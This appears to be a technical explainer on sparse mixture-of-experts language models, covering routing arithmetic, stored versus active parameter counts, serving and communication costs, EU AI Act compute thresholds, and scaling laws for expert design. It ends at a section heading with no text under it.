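# Sparse mixture-of-experts language models: how they add capacity, what their experts specialise in, and what that does not guarantee

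## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text and uses only part of the network for each piece of text. An ordinary model has one feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks, called experts, in many of its layers, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The model can therefore store many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it computes with at any one step. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) calls this a standard architecture for large language models.

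Researchers still disagree about how closely trained models match the picture their name suggests, a panel of specialists with one expert for law and another for chemistry. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nature of expert specialisation as controversial. Much of the dispute depends on what an expert receives, what it returns and how the router selects it, so this section starts with those mechanics, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

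### The layer without experts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "drastically" may be split into two tokens, "dras" and "tically". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises it layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, written h. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 43 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026).

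Each layer revises h twice:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h,\ \text{hidden states of earlier tokens})$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{FFN}(h)$$

Attention compares the token's hidden state with those of the tokens before it and adds in a weighted mix of information from the ones that match best. It is how the vector for "bank" comes to reflect that the sentence concerns a river. The feed-forward network, FFN, then works on each token's vector separately. In the form that Zhou and colleagues give for current models it is

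$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\,\right]$$

The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn h into a list of N numbers. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. W_down converts the result back to the width of h. Each of the N positions is a neuron and corresponds to one column of W_down, so the output is a sum of these fixed columns, each scaled by an amount that depends on h.

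Both updates add to h and never overwrite it. The running vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of h before each step.)

Some of the newest models keep several running vectors per token instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a widened residual stream, which in DeepSeek-V4-Flash consists of four parallel streams per token. Each layer blends the streams into one vector of ordinary width before it computes anything, then spreads its output back across them. The inside of the layer is unaffected, so the description below still applies.

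### Adding the experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps attention as it is and replaces the single FFN with E experts, FFN₁ to FFN_E, which normally have the same shape but different parameters. It also adds a router, usually a single matrix with one row, wᵢ, for each expert.

The router first scores every expert by multiplying its row with the hidden state, entry by entry, and summing:

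$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}$$

Next comes top-k selection. The layer keeps the set T of the k experts with the highest values and does not run the others. Finally it computes the selected experts' outputs and adds them up, each multiplied by a weight:

$$y = \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,\text{FFN}_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in T} p_j}$$

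The division in the last formula renormalises the weights of the selected experts so that they sum to one. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) gets the same weights by discarding the scores of the unselected experts before applying the softmax. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) skips the division and uses pᵢ itself as the weight. Instead of a softmax, some routers apply a sigmoid to each score, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of a softplus.

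Many models add one or more shared experts. These run for every token, whatever the router's scores, and their outputs enter the sum at full strength:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{j}\text{FFN}^{\text{shared}}_{j}(h) + \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,\text{FFN}_i(h)$$

The experts that run only when selected are then called routed experts. Dai and colleagues argue that the split reduces redundancy, because tokens that go to different experts may need some of the same knowledge, and without a shared path several experts would each have to learn it. They credit the prototype of this design to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who arrived at it in 2022 for engineering reasons. Designers still differ on whether to use shared experts. DeepSeek-V4 keeps them, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs 8 of its 128 experts per layer and has no shared expert, according to *The Evolution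 of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

### One token through four experts

In a layer with four routed experts and k = 2, a token's hidden state might yield the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Expert | Score z | e^z | Probability p | Top-2 weight g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | does not run |
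| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | does not run |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.48, gives the probabilities. The router selects experts 1 and 2, which have the highest probabilities. Dividing those two probabilities by their sum, 0.88, gives the weights 0.73 and 0.27. The layer saves computation by not running experts 3 and 4 for this token. Under the convention of Dai and colleagues, the same two experts would run with weights 0.64 and 0.24, so the routed output would point in the same direction but be about 12 per cent smaller.

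If the hidden state had only two numbers, and expert 1 returned (1, 0) and expert 2 returned (0, 4), the routed output would be 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4), or about (0.73, 1.08). If a shared expert returned (0.5, 0.5), the layer would add (1.23, 1.58) to the residual stream. The router weight alone is a poor guide to how much an expert contributed, because the size of the expert's output also matters. Expert 2 had just over a third of expert 1's weight but changed the residual stream more, because its raw output was larger. Zhou and colleagues account for this in their measure of a neuron's importance, which multiplies the routing weight by the neuron's activation and by the length of its column in W_down.

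The 0.64 reflects how far expert 1's score is above the others. It is not a 64 per cent chance that expert 1 is the right one for the token, although Lepikhin and colleagues come close to that reading when they describe the softmax value as indicating how good an expert is at processing the token. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would give the same result. Each score is the product of h and a row of weights that training has adjusted to improve the prediction of text, and the layer does not run experts 3 and 4 to see whether they would have done better.

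Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, run one expert per token, so the layer would return 0.64 × FFN₁(h). They keep the 0.64 because with k = 1 a renormalised weight would equal 1 whatever the scores were, and the prediction error would give the router no signal about how to change them. In the algorithm of Lepikhin and colleagues, the second expert runs only with a probability of twice its weight, about 54 per cent here, and only if it has room for more tokens. They reasoned that an expert with a very small weight is hardly worth running.

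### Every token and every layer selects again

The calculation above was for one token in one layer. The next token in the sentence has a different hidden state, so it gets its own scores. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with the tokens "More" and "Parameters", which their router sends separately through a layer of four experts. Each token in a prompt about chemistry, including a comma or the word "the", goes to the experts that score highest for it, rather than the whole prompt going to one expert.

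Attention has already mixed context into each token's vector, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. An expert receives only that one vector and returns another. It has no direct access to other tokens, because only attention combines information across them.

Some layers choose experts differently. In the first several layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function maps each token's number in the vocabulary to certain experts, so a given token reaches the same experts regardless of the surrounding text.

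Routing also happens separately in each layer. Each layer has its own router matrix and experts, with separate parameters, so expert 5 in layer 10 is unrelated to expert 5 in layer 11, and a claim about "expert 5" must specify the layer. The numbering is arbitrary even within a layer. Swapping experts 5 and 9, along with their rows in the router matrix, does not change what the model computes.

Each token follows a path through the model, which is the set of experts selected for it in each layer. The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of experts and layers. Dai and colleagues count 120 ways to choose 2 experts out of 16. If each expert is split into four smaller ones and the layer runs 8 out of 64, the count for a single layer rises to 4,426,165,368. Two layers that each choose 2 experts out of 16 allow 120 × 120 = 14,400 paths. Because every expert adds to the same residual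 stream, the selection in one layer changes the hidden state that later routers score.

### From whole networks to parts of a layer

The word "expert" was a more natural choice in the system it comes from, where each expert took the whole input and produced a whole answer. When a single network is trained on several different subtasks, learning one interferes with learning another. To address this, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) using several separate networks and a gating network that selects which of them handles each case. The idea dates to a talk that Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton gave at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988, according to a footnote in the paper.

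"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on telling four vowels apart from two acoustic measurements, using recordings of 75 speakers. Each expert could draw only one straight line through the data. The experts divided the task in a way that is easy to inspect, with some separating one pair of easily confused vowels and others separating the second pair. The mixtures matched the accuracy of conventional networks, 90 per cent on unseen speakers, in about half as many passes through the training data. Each mixture had four or eight experts, but only two or three ended up in use in every run.

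Part of that clean division came from the training objective. Jacobs and colleagues rejected an earlier formula that compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Under that formula, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up working on every case. To make the experts compete, they scored each one on its own complete answer. A modern layer blends its selected experts' outputs by adding them together. The residual stream adds the result to the outputs of earlier layers, and training scores only the final prediction. By their 1991 reasoning, this arrangement produces parts that cooperate, so there is no strong reason to expect the clean division seen in the vowel task.

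*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea of using a mixture of experts as one component of a larger network to work by Eigen and colleagues in 2013. That version still ran every expert on every input, so it saved no computation. Shazeer and colleagues added sparse selection in 2017. They placed a layer of up to 131,072 experts between two layers of an LSTM, a type of network commonly used for text before the Transformer (the attention-based design described above) replaced it. In one series of language models, they ran four experts for each word and kept the computation per word roughly constant. Raising the total number of experts from 4 to 4,096 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 45.0 to 34.1.

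They also reported that the experts became highly specialised. In a translation model, one expert's highest-weighted inputs were occurrences of the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading". Another's were words to do with speed, such as "rapidly", "swift" and "quick". These roles are much narrower than that of a network that solves half of a problem by itself. The examples were picked for display from 2,048 experts in one layer, so they show that such narrow patterns exist but not how common they are.

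Jacobs and colleagues noted without concern that their system used as few experts as it could. Shazeer and colleagues considered the same tendency a fault because it wasted capacity, so they added terms to the training objective to spread the work across experts. These terms were the first of many load-balancing methods.

Two projects at Google then added the sparse layer to the Transformer. Lepikhin and colleagues replaced every other feed-forward network with a layer of experts, ran at most two experts per token, and trained a model of 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and colleagues used only one expert per token and reached the trillion-parameter range. Earlier work had conjectured that a router needs at least two experts to compare. By 2026 the design was common among large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.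 DeepSeek-V4 uses it, and so do the models that Zhou and colleagues examine, which include several generations of Alibaba's Qwen, GLM-4.7-Flash and the fully open OLMoE.

The word "expert" is also still used in its older sense, to mean a complete model. The 2022 review describes a method called Branch-Train-Merge, in which each expert is a complete language model trained independently. The DeepSeek-V4 report uses both senses. The model's layers contain routed and shared experts in the sense of this section, but the "domain-specific experts" in the report's account of later training are entire models. DeepSeek trains a separate one for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trains a single final model to imitate them all. The procedure, as the report describes it, does not assign the mathematics model's skill to any particular routed expert in the final model.

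## Counting stored and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts because it uses only a few of the experts in each layer to process each token. The total count covers every parameter the model stores, and the active count covers those it uses for one token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) note in *Mixtral of Experts* that adding experts without changing how many each token uses raises the total but leaves the computation per token effectively constant. They call the total the "sparse" parameter count, which is easy to misread because it is the larger of the two. Both counts can be calculated from a few numbers in a model's published configuration.

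Each of an expert's three matrices has d × N entries, where d is the width of the hidden state and N is the expert's number of neurons, also called its width. One expert therefore has 3dN parameters. If a model has L mixture-of-experts layers, each with E routed experts and S shared experts of the same width, then

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{rest}} + L\,(E+S)\,3dN$$

$$P_{\text{active}} = P_{\text{rest}} + L\,(k+S)\,3dN$$

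P_rest is the number of parameters in the parts of the model that process every token: attention, the routers, the embeddings, and any ordinary feed-forward layers. The stored count exceeds the active count by L(E − k)3dN, which gives a quick check on published figures.

### Mixtral 8x7B in full

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, is small by current standards but is a convenient example because every layer has experts and there are no shared experts. Jiang and colleagues list the whole configuration: d = 4,096, N = 14,336, 32 layers, 8 experts per layer and 2 active. One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176.2 million parameters.

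| Part | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 layers × 8 (or 2) × 176.2 million | 45.10 | 11.27 |
| Attention | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Embeddings | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers and normalisation | 32 × 4,096 × 8, plus 0.3 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sum | | 46.70 | 12.88 |

The attention row covers four matrices per layer. The query and output matrices are each 4,096 by 4,096. The key and value matrices are narrower because Mixtral has only 8 key-value heads, compared with 32 query heads, and each head has 128 numbers. The embeddings consist of two tables of the same size. One holds a vector for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the other converts the final hidden state into a score for each token.

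Jiang and colleagues round Mixtral's stored and active parameter counts to 47 billion and 13 billion. *Dynamic Few-Shot Learning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024), which uses Mixtral as one of its test models, gives 46.7 billion and "less than 13B".

The name Mixtral 8x7B wrongly suggests a total of 56 billion parameters, and *Aurora* (2023), a paper on adapting Mixtral to Chinese conversation, describes the model as "8 experts, each with 7 billion parameters". The 7B presumably refers to Mistral 7B, an earlier model with the same architecture but only one feed-forward network per layer. By the sums above, such a model has 32 × 176.2 million + 1.6 billion, or 7.2 billion, parameters, and eight separate copies would have about 58 billion. Mixtral has 11 billion fewer because it stores the attention and embedding parameters only once.

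Mixtral contains 256 experts, 8 in each of 32 layers, with 176 million parameters each. It does not contain eight separable 7-billion-parameter models. Picking one expert from every layer and combining those 32 with the attention and embeddings does give a network of 7.2 billion parameters, but there are 8³² ways to do that, and none of these networks ran alone during training.

### Arithmetic per token

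Multiplying a vector by a matrix uses each entry of the matrix in one multiplication and one addition. A model therefore performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. For Mixtral, this comes to about 26 billion operations, about the same as for an ordinary (dense) model with 13 billion parameters.

This estimate leaves out one computation that uses no parameters, attention's comparison of the current token with earlier ones. In Mixtral, each earlier token adds roughly 4 × 4,096 operations per layer, half for the comparison and half for mixing in the result, or about 0.5 million over 32 layers. After 1,000 tokens, this adds 2 per cent to the total. At the full context of 32,768 tokens, it adds 17 billion operations, which increases the total by two thirds.

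The number of experts does not affect that computation, so at long contexts the active parameter count becomes a poor guide to the number of operations per token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. The reduction comes mainly from its attention, which compresses the earlier tokens.

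### Why memory follows the total

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, Mixtral's weights take up 93 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip can hold. The 12.9 billion parameters that one token uses would take up only 26 gigabytes, but the chips need access to the rest too, because each router selects its experts only when a token's hidden state reaches it. (The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception, because they use the fixed hash function and software could work out their selection in advance.) An operator can keep some experts in slower storage and fetch them when needed, which adds a delay, or remove some permanently, which can damage the model.

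Mixtral therefore does as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model but needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. The gap is wider in newer designs. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. It does less than half of Mixtral's arithmetic per token but needs about 238 gigabytes of memory to store its parameters at 16 bits each.

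Developers reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. DeepSeek stores the expert parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 bits and most of the others in 8. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts of 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 66.1 million parameters. The routed experts total 1.55 trillion parameters, which take up about 774 gigabytes at half a byte each. Everything else adds about 25 gigabytes, bringing the total to about 800 gigabytes, compared with 3.1 terabytes at 16 bits. The 800 gigabytes does not include the scaling factors that 4-bit and 8-bit formats also store.

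Each conversation also needs its own memory. The system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that attention does not have to recompute them. In Mixtral, each token adds 2 × 1,024 numbers per layer. Across all layers, that is 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or 4.3 gigabytes for a conversation that fills the context. Adding experts does not increase this memory.

### Large batches touch nearly every expert

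A serving system handles tokens from many users together, in a batch, so that it can read a matrix from memory once and apply it to many tokens. With one token, it reads only two of Mixtral's eight experts in each layer. If B tokens each chose k experts independently, and every expert were equally likely, the expected share of a layer's experts that at least one token needs would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}$$

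For Mixtral, the formula predicts that one token uses 25 per cent of the experts, 8 tokens use 90 per cent and 16 use 99 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs more tokens to reach a similar share because it runs only 6 of its 384 routed experts per token, but 256 tokens are enough to use 98 per cent. In practice, the experts used for different tokens are not independent. In a middle layer of Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues found that consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Real batches will therefore use somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts, though large batches of mixed text should still use most of them.

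Processing a large batch requires reading almost the whole model from memory, although each token uses only its active parameters. A modern AI chip can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so unless each expert has many tokens to process, the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights. If each of the B tokens in a batch is sent to k of E experts, an expert receives Bk/E tokens on average. A batch of 256 gives each Mixtral expert 64 tokens but each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4, whereas a dense model would apply every matrix to all 256. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe sparse models as better suited to batched workloads. An operator with little traffic pays for all the memory but leaves much of the computing power idle.

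When Mixtral serves a single user, the chip reads only 26 of the model's 93 gigabytes of weights for each token. If all the weights fit in memory, Mixtral can therefore generate text faster than a dense model of the same total size.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the company's newest large model at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, although both kinds of token use the same number of active parameters. Part of the difference is probably because the system can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to generate the answer one token at a time, reading the weights again at each step. Prices also reflect commercial decisions, so they are weak evidence about costs.

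### Moving tokens between chips

Eight hundred gigabytes is more than one chip holds, so operators spread each layer's experts over several chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In every layer, the system sends a token's hidden state to the chip that holds the selected expert, then sends the output back. A chip whose experts are selected more often slows down the others, which is one reason for load balancing.

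*DeepSeek-V4* works out when the traffic slows the model down. The outgoing hidden state takes one byte per number and the returning output takes two, so each selected expert costs 3d bytes of communication per token, or 21,504 bytes in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The expert itself performs two operations for each of its 3dN parameters, which is 6dN, or 132 million. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{6dN}{3d} = 2N = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

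The computation takes longer than the transfer if the chip's speed (in operations per second) divided by the speed of its connection (in bytes per second) is below 6,144. Good software can then run the transfer during the computation, so that it adds no time. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would need a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second to reach this threshold. DeepSeek argues that bandwidth beyond that point brings diminishing returns.

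The width of the hidden state cancels out, leaving only the expert's width N, so narrower experts need faster connections. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with N = 2,048, would need about 244 gigabytes per second for the same chip.

Hiding the transfer takes engineering work. DeepSeek's software divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and computes one wave while the tokens for the next are still travelling. In the company's own tests, this made general serving 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that did not merge the steps.

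### Models of 2026

The largest open-weight models are now far sparser than Mixtral. The table's figures for Kimi K3 come from the model card *Kimi K3*, by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Those for A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government project, come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Mistral AI gives the two parameter counts for Mistral Large 4, but the model's expert counts come from *Mistral Large 4*, a news.at report on the release of the weights.

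| Model | Total | Active | Active share | Routed experts (E) | Selected (k) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | 128 | 4 | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 256 | 8 | 1 |

The active share of parameters is larger than k/E in every row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 1.6 per cent of its routed experts for each token but uses 3.1 per cent of its parameters, because attention, the shared expert and the embeddings are used for every token. The selected routed experts account for about 24 billion of its 49 billion active parameters, or about half, compared with 88 per cent in Mixtral. A claim that a model "uses 2 per cent of itself" per token may therefore be based on the share of routed experts selected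 rather than the share of parameters used.

A.X K2 is a clean case of adding capacity without adding arithmetic. Its developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 in the previous version to 256, and the active count stayed at 33 billion. Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44 million parameters, so the change added 2.8 billion stored parameters to every mixture-of-experts layer. (Whether such additions improve a model enough to justify the memory depends on how they are sized and trained.)

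The simple formula can go wrong, as it does for Kimi K3. The model's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, and it has 896 experts, each 3,072 wide, in each of 92 layers. Putting these into 3dN gives 5.4 trillion parameters, nearly twice the published total. The model card lists a "latent MoE dimension" of 3,584, which suggests that the layer compresses the hidden state to half its width before the routed experts process it. With d = 3,584, the routed experts have 2.7 trillion parameters, which is consistent with the published total.

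### Which count regulation uses

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many stored parameters as active ones, a difference large enough to decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*).

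The European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate that number in an annex to its guidelines of 18 July 2025. Providers may multiply the number of chips by their time in use, peak speed and average utilisation, which requires no parameter count. Or they may multiply the number of training passes by the operations performed in each. For "some dense" language models, the annex simplifies the second method to 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 consists of two operations per parameter for the forward pass and about four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The Commission gives no such formula for sparse models. However, its general rule counts only operations performed, and an expert that does not run performs none, so the active parameter count fits that rule better than the total.

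DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives an estimated training compute of 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Counting all parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 32 times the threshold.

The model may still be above the threshold, because the lower figure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. The Commission also wants providers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic data, and it accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in the estimate. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. But providers may leave out the training of parent models used in distillation (training one model to imitate others), and this exemption seems to cover DeepSeek's separate specialist models.

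These rules may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's guidelines. The date may be an error, or it may refer to a new edition, so a provider close to the threshold should check which text is in force.

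## Choosing the number, size and sparsity of experts

Five choices largely determine a sparse model's total and active parameter counts: the number of routed experts in a layer (E), the number the router selects for each token (k), the width of each expert, the number of shared experts, and which layers keep an ordinary (dense) feed-forward network. Adding routed experts lets the model store more with the same arithmetic per token, but takes more memory. Selecting more of them adds arithmetic. Narrower experts give the router finer pieces to combine, but increase traffic between chips. Shared experts and dense layers process every token, so they use arithmetic that could have gone to selected experts.

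Training a trillion-parameter model for every combination of expert number, size and sparsity would cost far too much, so developers train many small models instead. They fit a formula, usually called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict how larger models will perform.

### Fitting a scaling law

The quantity to predict is normally the training loss. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a typical probability of about 25 per cent.

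Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained roughly 150 sparse models from scratch, with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They varied the model size, the number of tokens, the sparsity and the width of the experts, then fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{A^{\lambda}} + \frac{j}{A^{\delta}\,P^{\gamma}\,G^{\eta}} + e$$

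P is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A is the fraction of parameters that are active. G is the split factor, which is the width of the feed-forward network in a dense model of the same shape divided by the width of one expert. Sarkar and colleagues fitted the remaining constants to the observed losses, obtaining a = 8.462, b = 88.32, c = 0.1828, j = 0.7123, e = 0.3129, α = 0.1048, β = 0.2070, λ = 0.1249, δ = 0.5567, γ = 0.1702 and η = 0.9513. They excluded the largest tenth of their runs from the fit to test the formula, and its typical error on those runs was 0.008.

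One design they evaluate has 14.5 billion active parameters, an active share of 4.4 per cent (so about 330 billion parameters in total), a split factor of 4, and 1.42 trillion training tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Term | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a/P^α | total parameters | 0.525 |
| b/D^β | training tokens | 0.269 |
| c/A^λ | active share | 0.270 |
| j/(A^δ P^γ G^η) | share, size and split factor | 0.012 |
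| e | nothing | 0.313 |
| Sum | | 1.39 |

The paper's own figure for this design is 1.3898. Doubling the training tokens would lower the formula's predicted loss by 0.036 but double the training compute. Increasing the stored parameters from 165 billion to 330 billion, with the same active parameters and tokens, would lower the predicted loss by 0.014 with no extra arithmetic. With full-width experts (G = 1), the predicted loss would be 0.033 higher.

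The data closely determine only β and η. The other constants can change together and fit almost equally well, so the separate terms mean less than the table might suggest, and 0.270 is not a measurement of how much sparsity adds to the loss. Training the design would also take about 150 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the formula. Sarkar and colleagues use such predictions mainly to rank designs, which requires less accuracy than predicting the loss itself.

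The small runs also need suitable training settings, or the fit will favour one kind of model. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, found that the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls as the number of experts grows. By their formula, a model with 32 experts should use about 0.42 times the rate of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Using the dense model's rate for both would make the sparse model look worse than it is.

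### How sparse to go

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. In one series they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts in each layer from 2 to 256. The loss fell as the models became sparser. The sparsest setting, with 0.8 per cent of experts active, won at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula of Sarkar and colleagues behaves the same way: for a given number of training operations, it picks the sparsest design in the range they tested. (It would stop doing so at some point, because two of its terms grow without limit as A approaches zero.)

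A developer with a fixed cluster pays for time on chips rather than for operations. Chips spend part of that time waiting for data, and they wait longer with sparser models. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that, on 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared takes 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the densest. They therefore searched for the lowest loss a given cluster could reach in a given number of days.

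For 256 Nvidia B200 chips running for 20 days, the best design was the 330-billion-parameter one worked out above, although it would use only about 12 per cent of the chips' peak speed. A denser design would perform 58 per cent more useful operations in the same time but finish with a higher loss. Across a range of cluster sizes and durations, the best active share stayed between roughly 3.7 and 8.5 per cent, with no steady trend towards sparser models as compute budgets grew. Three of the four 2026 models in the previous section fall in that range, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 3.1 per cent, is just below it.

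Sarkar and colleagues tested their method by training only four designs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. The method correctly predicted how the four would rank in chip efficiency, but the evidence on loss is weaker. One design had the lowest loss for much of training when they compared designs at the same number of operations, and another did when they compared them at the same chip time. The method predicts this kind of reversal, but by the end of training the two designs' losses at equal operations were too close to tell apart.

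### Many small experts

Dai and colleagues' DeepSeekMoE design splits experts into smaller ones. Selecting 8 of 64 quarter-width experts instead of 2 of 16 full-width ones keeps the number of stored parameters and the amount of computation the same, apart from a slightly larger router. It increases the number of possible expert combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion.

Smaller experts are meant to let a token that needs a little of two kinds of knowledge use just that, without activating two large experts that each hold much else. If one of the 64 is a shared expert, the router chooses 7 of the other 63. That allows 553,270,671 combinations, an eighth as many as choosing 8 of 64, but the 63 do not each have to learn what every token needs.

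Krajewski and colleagues made granularity an explicit variable in scaling laws in 2024, and the early results suggested that finer experts were better. Tian and colleagues defined granularity as twice the width of the hidden state divided by the width of an expert, and varied it from 2 to 16 while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. The loss fell and then rose, with the best values at a granularity of about 8 to 12. Selecting 16 experts out of 512 instead of 2 out of 64 raises the number of possible combinations from 2,016 to about 10³⁰, but the finest models were not the best, so the number of combinations alone cannot explain why splitting helps. Tian and colleagues also found that uneven routing moved the best point towards larger experts, so part of the limit may come from how the router is trained.

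Sarkar and colleagues found that finer experts stopped helping sooner. Their runs improved up to G = 4, then levelled off or got slightly worse at G = 8 (3.2 and 6.4 on Tian and colleagues' scale), although their formula predicts that finer is always better because G appears only in a denominator. Finer experts also slow the cluster down. The finest design in their comparison took an estimated 2.66 times as long per useful operation as the coarsest.

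Large models of 2026 tend to have coarser experts than the optimum Tian and colleagues found, and the overhead of sending tokens between chips is a likely reason. On the same scale, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a granularity of 4.7 and A.X K2 has 7, compared with 0.6 for Mixtral.

### Selected experts, shared experts and dense layers

The remaining choices seem to matter less. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025) varied k while keeping the combined width of the selected experts roughly constant. Using a single expert or a very large number of small ones was generally worse than using a number in between.

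Tian and colleagues found that models without shared experts usually had a slightly higher loss, and that the best proportion of shared experts fell as the compute budget rose. They recommend a single shared expert for large models. Li and colleagues found that the size of the shared expert made very little difference. If the effect is that small, it is less surprising that Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared expert.

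Designers who use dense layers now tend to put them at the start of the model. Tian and colleagues replaced the first one to three sparse layers of 60-layer models with dense ones and saw almost no change in efficiency. This replacement reduces the number of stored parameters and avoids some uneven routing. The best number of dense layers was zero at 10¹⁸ operations and two or three at 3 × 10²⁰. Li and colleagues got their best results from one dense layer followed by sparse layers with shared experts. This arrangement beat the alternating dense and sparse layers that Lepikhin and colleagues used in 2020.

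### Equal active parameters, equal compute or equal memory

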